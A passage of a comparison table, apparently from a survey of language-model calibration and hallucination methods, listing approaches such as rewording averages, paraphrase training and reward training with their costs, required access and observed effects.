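| Average over rewordings | One scoring call per wording | Token probabilities or text output | No | Perhaps slightly |
| Disagreement among rewordings | One answer per wording, plus meaning checks | Text output | Only after rescaling | Flags hard questions, but not repeated mistakes |
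| Neighbouring questions | Over 100 calls per fact, with known answers | Text output | No | Flags fragile right answers |
| Paraphrase training | Fine-tuning without human labels | Model weights | In four of six guard models | Unclear |
| Matching clean outputs | Fine-tuning on pairs of questions | Model weights | Hardly | Partly |
| NOVA | Fine-tuning on about 2,000 filtered examples | Model weights | Partly | Yes |
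| Reward training | Reinforcement learning with marked answers | Model weights | Yes | Mixed, better after CalibSFT |
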